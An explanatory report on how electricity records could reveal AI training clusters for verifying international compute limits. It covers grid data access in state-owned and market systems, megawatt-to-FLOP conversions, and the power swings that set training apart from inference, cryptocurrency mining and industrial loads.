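# Electricity use as a sign of AI training clusters on state-owned and market grids

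## What a training cluster takes from a grid and who can see it

Large artificial intelligence systems run in buildings full of specialised chips, and a big building draws as much electricity as a town. Power companies measure their customers' electricity use to bill them and keep the grid stable. Their records are therefore one possible way to learn that a large AI computing site exists, how big it is and what its owner does with it, even if the owner would rather not say. How well this works depends partly on the chips and partly on the country. In China, government-owned companies run the whole network of wires, while in most of the United States and Europe many regulated companies share the job and different companies hold the records.

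An AI model of the sort behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers called weights. A training run is the long computation that sets them. Thousands of chips process batches of data at the same time, pool their results, adjust the weights slightly and repeat, for weeks or months. A training cluster is a set of AI chips networked together to carry out one such run, with fast links because the chips have to exchange results at every step. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer customers' questions. The same chips can do both training and inference, and a cluster that trains a model in spring may well run it for customers in autumn.

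Much of the interest in finding clusters comes from people who want limits on training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a pact led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Countries would declare their chips, and rivals who do not trust each other would want to check the declarations. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list energy monitoring among the methods a country can use without the other side's consent, but say the grid data might have to come from espionage. Researchers disagree about how much to rely on energy monitoring. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart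 (2024) prefer tracking chips through their supply chain to trying to spot a secret data centre, though the 2025 draft still lists power monitoring as a way to find chips.

### Power, energy and overheads

Power is a rate, measured in megawatts (MW), and energy is an amount, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A cluster that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh in a day and 216,000 MWh over a ninety-day training run. A factory that draws 200 MW for twelve hours and then shuts down uses the same energy that day, but its load, the power it draws at a given moment, is twice as high while it runs. Load limits how many chips can work at once, while energy is closer to a measure of how much work they did.

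Official statistics mostly report energy, often for a whole year, and a yearly figure gives only the average power. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) puts the electricity use of US data centres at about 176 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million MWh each) in 2023, an average of roughly 20,000 MW. Writers often confuse energy with power. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 terawatts of electricity* gives terawatts where the article gives terawatt-hours, and 82 terawatts would be several times the capacity of all the world's power stations.

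A data centre's IT power feeds its servers, storage and network equipment. Its facility power also includes cooling, lighting, losses in power supplies and other overheads. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI data centres, distinguishes two versions. Ordinary PUE compares average energy use over a period; Google's fleet averaged 1.09 in 2025. Peak PUE compares facility and IT power capacity, and is somewhat higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better information. The meter at the site boundary measures facility power, so a reading of 140 MW at full load means 100 MW of computing equipment if the ratio is 1.4, and about 117 MW if it is 1.2.

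Chips also differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022; Epoch AI sets it at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ low-precision (8-bit) operations per second. The unit measures speed, so the power needed per H100-equivalent varies by chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, uses a rule of thumb of about 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly right for H100s but too high for newer chips that do more work per watt.

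### From the power station to the meter

Electricity leaves a power station at high voltage, which reduces losses on the way. It travels along transmission lines to a substation, where transformers step the voltage down, and then along local distribution lines to the customer. This route, as described by EPA, the US environmental regulator, fits a house or a shop, but a big data centre usually takes its supply straight from the transmission network through its own substation. The Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 (2026) reports in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* that the North American grid reliability body has submitted a reliability standard to federal regulators covering data centres that take 50 MW or more at 100 kilovolts or above. If a data centre's substation serves nobody else, measuring the flow through it is nearly as good as reading the customer's meter.

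Somebody records the flow at each of these points, at very different speeds.

A power station's owner meters its output continuously, because that output earns the station its money, and the grid's control room follows it second by second. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) also collects an annual report on existing and planned generators, Form EIA-860 (EIA, 2025). None of these records can show where the electricity went, because power from all stations mixes on the grid.

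Transmission control rooms typically poll lines and substations every few seconds, and about every five minutes the operators of American power markets decide which power stations should run. Some substations have faster sensors called phasor measurement units, which report 30 or 60 times a second. Grid companies installed them to detect disturbances and mostly don't share the data.

The utility reads the customer's meter and sends the bill. Modern meters commonly store the average load for every fifteen, thirty or sixty minutes, and a large customer often pays for its highest such average as well as for its energy. The utility therefore has a load profile, the pattern of a load over time, for every large site it serves. Past the meter, the wires typically belong to the customer, as CenterPoint Energy's *How electricity gets to you* explains to households in its area. The same is true of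 a campus of server halls, so the utility knows the campus's total load but not how it divides among buildings or machines. If the campus runs its own gas turbines, the utility may not even know the total.

Public statistics include very little of this detail. EIA (2025) lists ten electric power surveys, some annual, some monthly and one daily, which go to the companies that produce, transmit, deliver and sell electricity, not to consumers. The daily survey gives hourly demand for each balancing area, the territory in which one operator matches supply and demand, and a balancing area can have millions of customers. According to Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*, the sales surveys tend to sort customers only into residential, commercial, industrial and transport. They therefore combine a cluster's use with that of other customers in its category.

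The well-known totals for American data centres come from models. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, bases its totals on equipment shipments, the annual electricity use of each type of device and simulations of cooling. The Harvard-led study behind the 82 TWh figure multiplied each site's capacity by the hours in a year and an assumed rate of use. Its 403 sites averaged 39.9 MW, which implies an average rate of a little under 60% of capacity, and nobody checked that rate against meters. The study put its 142 Virginia sites at about 15% of the state's electricity sales, while Dominion Energy, the largest seller there, has estimated that data centres bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. The two percentages do not directly contradict each other, because they have different bases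 and the study counted only very large sites that it could confirm. However, Dominion has billing records, while the study worked from building footprints.

### Who owns, who publishes, who can compel

Who owns a grid, what it publishes, and who can force it or its customers to disclose information are separate facts, though people often say "state-owned grid" when they mean a secretive one, or one where the government can look up anything it likes. The Tennessee Valley Authority belongs to the US federal government, and its hourly demand appears in the same public data as that of the private utilities around it. Norway's state-owned transmission company also publishes a great deal.

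ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has collected much more information about data centres than the public will see. After a directive from the governor, it sent them a survey of more than 250 questions on energy, water and other matters. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects in the audit responded. ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, and offered to give each site's county instead of its coordinates. By the morning of 3 December 2026, six had said they were open to it. The regulators will not publish a list of those who declined. Texas residents will get an aggregate report and the individual answers of the few developers who agree.

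Federal collection is heading the same way. On 27 November 2026 EIA proposed an annual survey of every US data centre with at least 1 MW of IT capacity, which it expects to reach about 1,400 respondents. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency would collect figures for each facility but publish only aggregates, under a confidentiality statute, and it is unclear from the notice whether responses would be mandatory. EIA does appear to be moving toward a mandatory survey. EIA (2026) first ran voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC area, and told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter that they were a way to find good questions for a mandatory survey. Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners* reports that President Trump signed a law on 3 December, and 商傳媒 reports that this law also tells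 EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its annual return from utilities. 商傳媒 also reports that federal regulators approved a rule requiring utilities to enter customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. The federal government may soon hold much more data on individual sites than it publishes.

A market grid here means a power system with separate, regulated companies and published market data. *Electricity 101*, a glossary from Resources for the Future, distinguishes generators from the utilities that own the lines and the retailers that sell to consumers in some regions. Parts of the United States still have vertically integrated utilities that own the power stations, lines and meters. An independent operator typically runs the wholesale market and publishes prices and demand, and regulators take evidence in public. But meter readings are held by about 3,000 American distribution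 companies, according to National Grid's *Where does electricity come from?*, so no single office can look up all the large loads in the country. Journalists and foreign analysts can therefore learn a lot about the system but little about any one customer.

A state-owned grid operator is a government-owned company that runs transmission and distribution. China has two very large ones. State Grid covers most of the country and supplies more than a billion people, and China Southern Power Grid covers five provincial-level regions in the south. A smaller regional company runs the grid in western Inner Mongolia. Separate firms, many of them also state-owned, generate the power. Within its territory, the grid company owns the high-voltage lines, runs the dispatch, approves new connections and reads the meters, so it can follow a large customer from the application for a substation to the latest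 quarter-hour of load. The state appoints the company's managers and can ask them for this data. The public mostly sees monthly national totals by broad sector. Some provinces, including Guangdong and Shanxi, run spot markets for electricity over state-owned wires.

### Large, computing, training

To find a training cluster, an observer has to determine whether there is a large load, whether the load is computing, and whether the computing is training. Evidence for one of these is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

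A utility can easily tell that a load exists. *How to Catch a GPU* treats a continuous 10 MW as visible at the utility level, although an owner who generates power off the grid can avoid this. Outsiders without meter data have a harder time. Epoch AI works from news, permits, company statements and satellite images, which can show telltale signs such as a substation next to rows of cooling units and backup generators. It estimates that its database held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Some of the shortfall arises because Epoch AI gives priority to the sites with the most computing capacity and, with some exceptions, leaves out those that opened before 2024, but most of the owners in the database were not hiding their sites.

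Size alone does not identify an AI cluster, because a large load may not be a computer at all, or may be computers doing other work, such as mining cryptocurrency. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount, and an EIA tally of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW.

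A confirmed AI data centre may be running only inference, so Wasil and colleagues treat an unauthorised data centre and an unauthorised training run at a known one as separate violations. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying chip activity from power consumption was likely to be difficult against a determined state. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) provides some evidence to the contrary. In that study, a power meter outside the chips detected training hidden in a declared inference workload from the regular pattern of its steps. Training steps typically last seconds or less, so this pattern disappears in fifteen-minute billing averages and monthly sales figures.

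## Turning megawatts into computing capacity

An observer who learns that a site draws 174 MW still has to work out how much computing that power supports. The easiest method is to calculate the load of a cluster whose chips are known, then reverse the calculation.

### From chips to megawatts

The formulas in Epoch AI's *Methodology* go in two steps:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

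Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Server power per chip is the draw of a whole server divided by the number of AI chips in it, so it includes the server's ordinary processors, memory and networking hardware. The factor of 1.14 accounts for computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI chose this number after consulting experts and studying the reference design of one Nvidia system, the GB200 NVL72. It applies the number to every type of chip, so it is only approximate for older ones.

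The servers in a cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw about 128 MW, since Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1.275 kW per chip. Multiplying by 1.14 gives 145 MW of IT power, and a peak PUE of 1.2 or 1.4 gives 174 or 204 MW for the facility. The chips themselves draw up to 700 watts each, or 70 MW in total, so an estimate based only on chip ratings is far too low.

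Published rules of thumb often leave out overheads. Scher and Thiergart put 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, which roughly covers the servers alone. With overheads, the same chips need 9 to 10 MW at the meter. The 10 MW rule in *How to Catch a GPU* is too low for the same reason, since 10,000 actual H100s need 17 to 20 MW with overheads. The rule happens to fit the newest Nvidia sites much better.

### From megawatts to operations

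To go the other way, divide the facility power by the peak PUE to get IT power, and then:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × 1.14)

Server overhead is the ratio of a server's total power to the power of its AI chips, about 1.82 for the H100. Each H100 accounts for about 1.45 kW of IT power. A site with a load of 174 MW and a peak PUE of 1.2 has 145 MW of IT power, enough for 100,000 H100s. For servers from makers other than Nvidia, Epoch AI replaces the two overheads with a single factor of 1.74.

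Draft agreements on AI set their limits in FLOP, which takes one more step:

Operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

If the 100,000 H100s run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the facility uses about 375 GWh (375,000 MWh) at full load. At peak speed throughout, the chips would perform 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, but real training never gets near the peak, because chips wait for data and for each other. At an assumed 35% of peak, the run performs about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The total is proportional to that percentage, so 20% would give 3 × 10²⁶ and 50% nearly 8 × 10²⁶. Electricity use could be almost the same in all three cases. A chip can draw most of its rated power while doing a third of its peak arithmetic, since moving data also takes energy.

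Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, allows a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh. That is 1.26 kWh per H100-hour, compared with 1.74 in the example. The two figures match if the chips drew on average 72% of full load, which is plausible, since Epoch AI says that the data centres in its database typically average 60 to 80% of capacity. Epoch AI also puts the run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which implies that the chips achieved about 29% of their 8-bit peak. Epoch AI based its estimates for Grok 4 on what was known about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up, so the check only shows that the example is roughly right.

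### What an observer does not know

The example assumed H100s. A grid operator can read the megawatts on a meter but can't tell which chips are using them, and the type of chip affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. The table lists the IT power needed per unit of computing capacity for each mix of chips, based on Epoch AI's estimates, and the computing capacity that the example's 145 MW of IT power would support.

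| Site or chip | Main chips | IT power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents from 145 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene (Texas) | Nvidia | 0.81 kW | 179,000 |
| Colossus 2 (Memphis) | Nvidia | 0.84 kW | 172,000 |
| New Carlisle (Indiana) | Amazon | 1.27 kW | 114,000 |
| The worked example | Nvidia H100 | 1.45 kW | 100,000 |
| Huawei Horinger (Inner Mongolia) | Huawei | 2.10 kW | 69,000 |
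| Horinger, planned building | Huawei | about 3.6 kW | 40,000 |

For many sites, Epoch AI estimates computing capacity from the power and the likely chip, so these ratios mostly restate chip specifications. They still agree reasonably well with the known power draw of Nvidia's hardware. *Electricity Demand and Grid Impacts of AI Data Centers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives about 120 kW for a GB200 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 of Nvidia's B200 chips. That is 1.67 kW per chip, or 1.9 kW with the 1.14 overhead. A B200 has about two and a half times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so each H100-equivalent needs roughly 0.75 kW, a little below the figures for the Nvidia sites.

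Huawei's chips need much more power for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a campus near Hohhot with Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power. That is about two and a half times as much power per unit of computing as the newest Nvidia sites use. In early November 2026 the campus had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's site in Memphis, and about 18% of its IT power. The gap may widen, because Epoch AI expects a building with newer Ascend 950 chips to open there in early 2028, adding 135 MW of IT power but only 37,000 H100-equivalents. That projection is based on a reported capacity of 100,000 chips and an assumption that racks will be 76% full.

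Even the 910C comparison may overstate how well Huawei's chip performs in training. Epoch AI counts peak 8-bit operations, whether integer or floating-point, while most of the largest training runs, as far as it knows, use floating-point numbers. A chip that is fast only with integers would score well on this measure and do worse in training. An analyst who knows the chip can still get the total wrong by confusing precisions. An H100's 16-bit peak is about half its 8-bit peak, so in the example "35% of peak" is 5 × 10²⁶ operations if the peak is 8-bit and under 3 × 10²⁶ if it is 16-bit.

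PUE is another unknown. If the example's 174 MW site has a peak PUE of 1.4 instead of 1.2, it holds about 86,000 H100s. Chen and colleagues list typical PUE values of about 1.02 to 1.04 for servers immersed in fluid and 1.1 to 2.9 for air cooling, so knowing the cooling method can narrow the estimate, though not always by much.

The chip estimate also depends on whether 174 MW is a peak or an average. If it is an average and the site runs at 60 to 80% of capacity, the peak would be 218 to 291 MW, which corresponds to 125,000 to 167,000 H100s. Treating an average from official energy statistics as the site's peak therefore undercounts the chips. Analysts can also overstate a site's energy use by multiplying its permitted capacity by the hours in a year.

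If the meter shows a full-load peak of 174 MW and nothing else is known, the site could have between 59,000 and 179,000 H100-equivalents, assuming a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4 and chips somewhere between the current Horinger mix and Abilene's. Scher and Thiergart use 20% and 40% of peak performance as illustrative figures for inference and training. At those rates, 90 days of work comes to between 2 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations, a sixfold range even though the meter reading is exact.

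Analysts usually have some evidence of which chips a site uses. When Epoch AI lacks hardware details, it looks at which chips the owner was buying and assumes that they go into service about a quarter after the sale. For a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes B200s. This works because Nvidia and the cloud companies report a good deal about their sales and spending, so it would work badly for a government that had smuggled or stockpiled its chips. Where the number and type of chips are known, Epoch AI trusts the power estimate it calculates from them more than one based on the cooling equipment visible outside. It estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, not counting uncertainty about the chips themselves.

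### Efficiency over time

The conversion from megawatts to chips also goes out of date. Scher and Thiergart, citing Epoch AI, say that chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Over three years that is a factor of 4.1, so a cluster with the same computing capacity as the 174 MW one would need only about 43 MW. At the slower rate given in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), it would need about 64 MW.

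The slower rate of growth in computing capacity per watt seems safer to use. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, and the record for power every ten months. That is growth of about 3.3 and 2.3 times a year, which implies that capacity per watt grows about 1.4 times a year. This agrees with the slower rate, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI derives much of the computing series from the power series.

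As chips become more efficient, a reporting rule written in megawatts that catches a 100 MW cluster today would, without a lower threshold, miss a cluster with the same computing capacity a few years later. This applies only to owners who can get new chips. Huawei is still limited to 5 to 7 nanometre-class manufacturing, according to Epoch AI, and its first Ascend chip built with a stacking technique meant to get around that limit will not arrive until 2030. A Chinese cluster of domestic chips, or a covert cluster assembled from old H100s, should therefore stay easier to see on the grid than an American cluster with the same capacity.

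### The largest sites and runs

The biggest sites are now far larger than the worked example. Epoch AI's latest database, which covers 99 sites, lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW of IT power and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves the AI company Anthropic, is second at 1,037 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene is third at 824 MW. The 99 sites together have 15.7 GW (15,700 MW) of IT capacity and 20.4 GW of facility capacity, so overheads average about 30% of IT capacity.

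These rankings change within weeks. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. The largest project in the ranking is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028.

New Carlisle has about 210 MW more IT power than Abilene but about 200,000 fewer H100-equivalents, because Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips. Ranking sites by electrical load would therefore wrongly place New Carlisle above Abilene in computing capacity.

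Individual training runs have grown too, although far less information about them is public. Chen and colleagues cite estimates of 1.29 GWh for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and over 50 GWh for GPT-4. Grok 4's 310 GWh is about 240 times the GPT-3 figure. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the power drawn by the largest runs had been growing 2.2-fold a year, while the amount of computation they used grew four- to fivefold a year. More efficient hardware and longer runs accounted for the difference. The largest runs then drew more than 100 MW, and Epoch AI forecast that the largest in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW.

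Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* tracks the largest run in Epoch AI's database of models. In August 2026 the known record was still just over 100 MW, barely higher than a year earlier, though Colossus 2 alone could power a run roughly ten times that size. Developers have probably trained larger models without publishing enough for anyone to estimate the power, and they are probably also dividing their sites among many jobs. Epoch AI's estimates of how much computing the leading developers use count research, training and inference together.

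A site's power capacity therefore limits how much computing it can do, but the owner may use that capacity in many ways. Epoch AI cautions that its ranking lists capacity rather than power drawn, and that a data centre may run many workloads in parallel or divide its chips among several users. Even 90 days of metered full load at the 174 MW site could come from one run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, ten runs a tenth of that size, or a chatbot service with no training. The site could also be handling part of a larger run. Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained its largest first-generation Gemini model across several data centres at once, so no single meter would have shown the size of the run.

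## Telling training apart from other steady loads

Changes in a site's load over time sometimes show whether the site is training a model, but a single reading does not. Thousands of chips in a training run compute and pause together, so the load swings in a way that few other electricity users' loads do. The best measurements come from the companies that build AI data centres, who worry that these swings could damage the power grid.

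### One step of training

In each training step, every chip takes a different share of a small batch of data. In the forward pass, it runs the data through the model to get predictions, and in the backward pass, it calculates how each weight should change to improve the predictions. Because the chips have processed different data, they pool their results in an exchange called an all-reduce. Every chip then makes the same update, and the next step begins.

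A chip draws close to its maximum power during the two passes and can drop close to idle during the exchange. No chip can start the next step until the slowest one has finished, so power drops across the whole cluster at once. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of rack power supply, gives the example of 50,000 chips that draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. An H100's power falls by this 80% within milliseconds. The fall at the site's meter would be proportionally smaller, since the 35 MW covers only the chips. By the method in the previous section, a site with 50,000 H100s and a peak PUE of 1.2 draws about 87 MW. If only the chips' power changed, the site's load would go from 87 MW to 59 MW and back in every step.

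Chips also pause together at less regular times. The cluster periodically saves a copy of the half-trained model, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware fault doesn't destroy weeks of work, and the chips do little while the copy goes to storage. When a part fails, the whole run stops, then resumes from the last checkpoint. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the causes of power swings.

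Faster training software tends to make the swings smaller. Chips idle less if they keep computing while they exchange data, but most runs still have a significant wait at each step, according to Choukse and colleagues. Asynchronous training, in which chips don't wait for each other, would remove the lockstep, but it tends to produce less accurate models.

### Measured swings

Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia published power readings from racks of H100s during a large training job. Most of the energy in the fluctuations lay between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or between one cycle every five seconds and three cycles a second. In other jobs a cycle can last tens of seconds. They say the largest jobs swing by tens or hundreds of megawatts, but there is less evidence for the size of the swings than for their timing, because the published readings cover racks rather than a whole site.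 For swings of tens of megawatts within one data centre, they cite a case study by Supermicro, a server maker that helped build xAI's Colossus cluster.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data centre with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. When one training job uses most of the chips, their power swings add up to large swings for the whole data centre. The racks' peaks are only milliseconds apart, which reduces the combined swing slightly.

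The size of the swing also gives a minimum size for the run. If an H100's power draw can swing by at most about 560 watts, a 28 MW swing needs at least 50,000 H100s working in step. A run that overlaps computing and communication swings less, so it would need more GPUs to produce the same swing. Ten separate runs on the same site would have different step lengths, so their swings would partly cancel.

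Researchers outside these companies have little data. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) uses three representative load profiles and mentions the absence of real-world data.

### What each record can show

Most electricity records average the load over some interval, which removes any variation much faster than that interval. The table uses the 87 MW site, with a 28 MW swing and a five-second step.

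| Record | What remains of the swing | What an analyst can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly bill | Nothing | Total energy, and often the highest short-term average |
| Hourly or 15-minute meter | Less than 0.1 MW | Daily rhythm, long plateaus, starts, stops and long interruptions |
| One-second averages | Nearly all of it | Slow steps, checkpoints and restarts |
| Grid sensor, 30 or 60 readings a second | All of it | Step length, depth of the swing and changes in either |

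A monthly bill can still rule out a factory that works one shift a day if the average load is close to the peak, because the site must then have run near that peak almost all month.

Fifteen-minute readings can show when a run starts and ends, if the site has no other work to fill the gap, but they are poor at catching brief events. If the chips' power fell by 28 MW for one minute while the cluster saved a checkpoint, that quarter-hour's average would fall by about 2 MW, which ordinary variation could easily hide. For scheduling, utilities generally compare planned with actual use at intervals of five to fifteen minutes, according to Choukse and colleagues.

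One-second averages of power can show the swings from slow training steps, but they remove at least two-thirds of the swing from any step shorter than a second, and all of it if the step lasts exactly one second. Even a cluster's owner may lack a good record of the swings. Power supplies in Meta's racks average their readings over one second, and Meta logs one of these averages every few seconds. Ardestani and colleagues considered using their monitoring data to start and stop a program that evens out the swings, but found the data too slow.

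A phasor measurement unit, the grid sensor in the table, is fast enough for the whole range that Choukse and colleagues measured, but it has to be on the line that feeds the site. An analyst who saw a regular swing on a distant sensor could mistake a faulty generator for a training run. In January 2019, an unstable power station in Florida, a source of about 200 MW, set off oscillations in the grid that stopped only when its operator took the generating unit out of service.

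### Inference and other look-alikes

Chips running inference don't work in lockstep as they do in training, because users send requests independently and some chips start an answer while others finish. Their total power use follows demand. Chen and colleagues describe short, unpredictable bursts on top of a strong daily pattern that peaks in business or social hours. Their chart comparing training with inference comes from experiments on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, so it is weak evidence of how a large commercial service's power use would look at the meter. A service with users on every continent has steadier demand through the day, and its owner can fill the quiet hours with other work. A load that stays flat over a week could therefore be inference or training.

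Bitcoin mines are the easiest loads to mistake for training clusters, since they are also buildings full of computers with similar power and cooling. Mining machines work independently and don't need to pause together, so a mine's load should show no regular steps. Electricity is a miner's main running cost, and many miners switch off when it gets expensive. Ardestani and colleagues say that an AI company spends far more on chips and buildings than on electricity, so it loses more by stopping than it saves. A site that shuts down during price spikes is therefore more likely to be a mine, and hourly data are enough to detect these shutdowns.

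Some factories look even steadier than a training cluster in hourly data. An aluminium smelter passes current through its cells day and night, because the metal freezes if the power stays off for more than a few hours. Chip factories run their clean rooms around the clock, and many chemical plants that split compounds with electricity also run continuously. None of these sites should have the pulse that training produces every second or so, but fifteen-minute data cannot show whether the pulse is there. Analysts therefore usually have to tell them from training clusters by what they can see on the ground.

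Other loads can resemble training even in fast records. An electric arc furnace melts scrap steel with an unstable arc, and its load can jump by tens of megawatts within seconds, but the jumps are irregular and the furnace stops between melts. Large scientific simulations are harder to distinguish from training because supercomputers also alternate between computing and exchanging results. However, few supercomputers are nearly as large as the biggest AI sites.

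### What grid operators have noticed

Grid operators first noticed data centres suddenly disconnecting from the grid. A site may do this to protect equipment that is sensitive to short dips in voltage, and if many sites disconnect at once, the grid suddenly has too much generation. The timeline in *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026) begins with a loss of data centre load in July 2024. Lauby is chief engineer of NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports a larger loss in 2026, when data centres shed 3 GW within seconds from the grid that PJM operates in Virginia and a dozen other states.

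On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, about computing loads. It was the third such alert in NERC's history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to sudden load reductions by customers and "significant oscillations that occur in seconds".

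The disconnections are not evidence of training, since an ordinary cloud data centre can drop off the grid in the same way. The oscillations are closer to the pattern that training produces, but NERC's summary does not attribute them to training, and a regular rhythm near data centres can have other causes. Chen and colleagues describe oscillations in a part of Dominion Energy's territory with many data centres, where the trigger was a voltage sag that recurred once a second.

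NERC also found that grid companies knew little about how data centres behave. According to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*, it examined 33,282 MW of operating data centre load, and the companies' modelling tools could not predict how 77% of it would respond to a disturbance. The companies did know the load's location and size, which is much of what an observer looking for clusters would want from them.

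NERC's alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) recommends seven actions, two of which would help to identify training. It says planners should ask each site's owner what the site is for, with AI training, inference and cryptocurrency mining as separate answers, and percentages if it has several uses. It also says transmission companies should install recorders that run continuously at low resolution and switch to high resolution when an event occurs. NERC also recommends a new study when a site changes its use, such as when a cryptocurrency mine or data warehouse becomes an AI training facility. Such a change might barely affect the site's monthly energy use.

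The actions are not compulsory, although grid companies had to report on their progress by 3 August. *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that on 16 July federal energy regulators ordered NERC to file new compulsory standards for computing loads by the end of the year. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent the regulators separate proposals in November. An owner could give a false answer about its use, and a planner with only fifteen-minute data would struggle to check it.

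In *Certificates without Electrons?*, the economists Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026) used grid data to compare areas near AI companies' data centres with similar areas elsewhere, before and after the release of large models. They estimate that AI activity worsened nearby power quality by the equivalent of half an outage to one outage a year, but improved it near sites with their own generation. The method requires a known release date and site, so it can measure the effects of known clusters but is unlikely to find hidden ones. Golden and colleagues could verify training information for only four models.

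### Equipment that flattens the load

Grid companies want customers to remove the same power swings that might reveal training. Choukse and colleagues give an example of a utility's limits, under which no more than 20% of the energy in a load's fluctuations may fall between 0.1 and 20 hertz. That range covers nearly all the fluctuations they measured in training, and they describe three ways to comply.

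One way to smooth the power swings of training is to give the chips pointless work while they wait. Choukse and colleagues built software that runs extra matrix multiplications whenever a chip's activity drops, which slows training by less than 5%. Meta uses a similar program on its 150 MW site. It runs all the time, yields when real work needs the chip, and can draw nearly 800 watts per chip. Ardestani and colleagues report a slowdown of less than 3% and training pulses that were "completely mitigated".

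Nvidia has built power smoothing into its GB200 hardware, with limits on how fast power may rise or fall, a minimum power level, and a timer that holds the chip at that level for a while after work stops. In a simulation using an H100 power trace, Choukse and colleagues set the minimum at 90% of the chip's rated power and found that energy use rose by 10.5%. The chips' power could still vary by about 20% of their rating, so a job that draws 100 MW could swing by about 20 MW. That would exceed a 10 MW limit on swings, and a fast sensor on the site's own line should easily detect it.

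The third way is to store energy during the pauses and release it during the computing, which wastes much less energy. The rack power supply in *EasyRider* turns a sudden 80% drop into a gradual change over tens of seconds. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) also uses energy storage, and discusses connection rules that would limit the size of oscillations at each frequency. Storage handles fast swings more easily than slow ones. Choukse and colleagues say that covering the start and end of a run would take a lot of expensive capacity that would rarely be used.

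The pulse will therefore become less useful to observers over time, particularly where grid companies are strict. Owners have a legitimate reason to install smoothing equipment, so its presence is not evidence of concealment. Smoothing doesn't hide the size of the load, and the software and chip-level methods increase energy use. An analyst who converts a site's energy into operations, as in the previous section, could overestimate the operations by about a tenth if the chips fill their pauses with dummy calculations. Smoothing that protects a grid may also leave a ripple that a sensitive instrument could detect, and Meta's result doesn't show whether its site still has one.

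### Readings from inside the data centre

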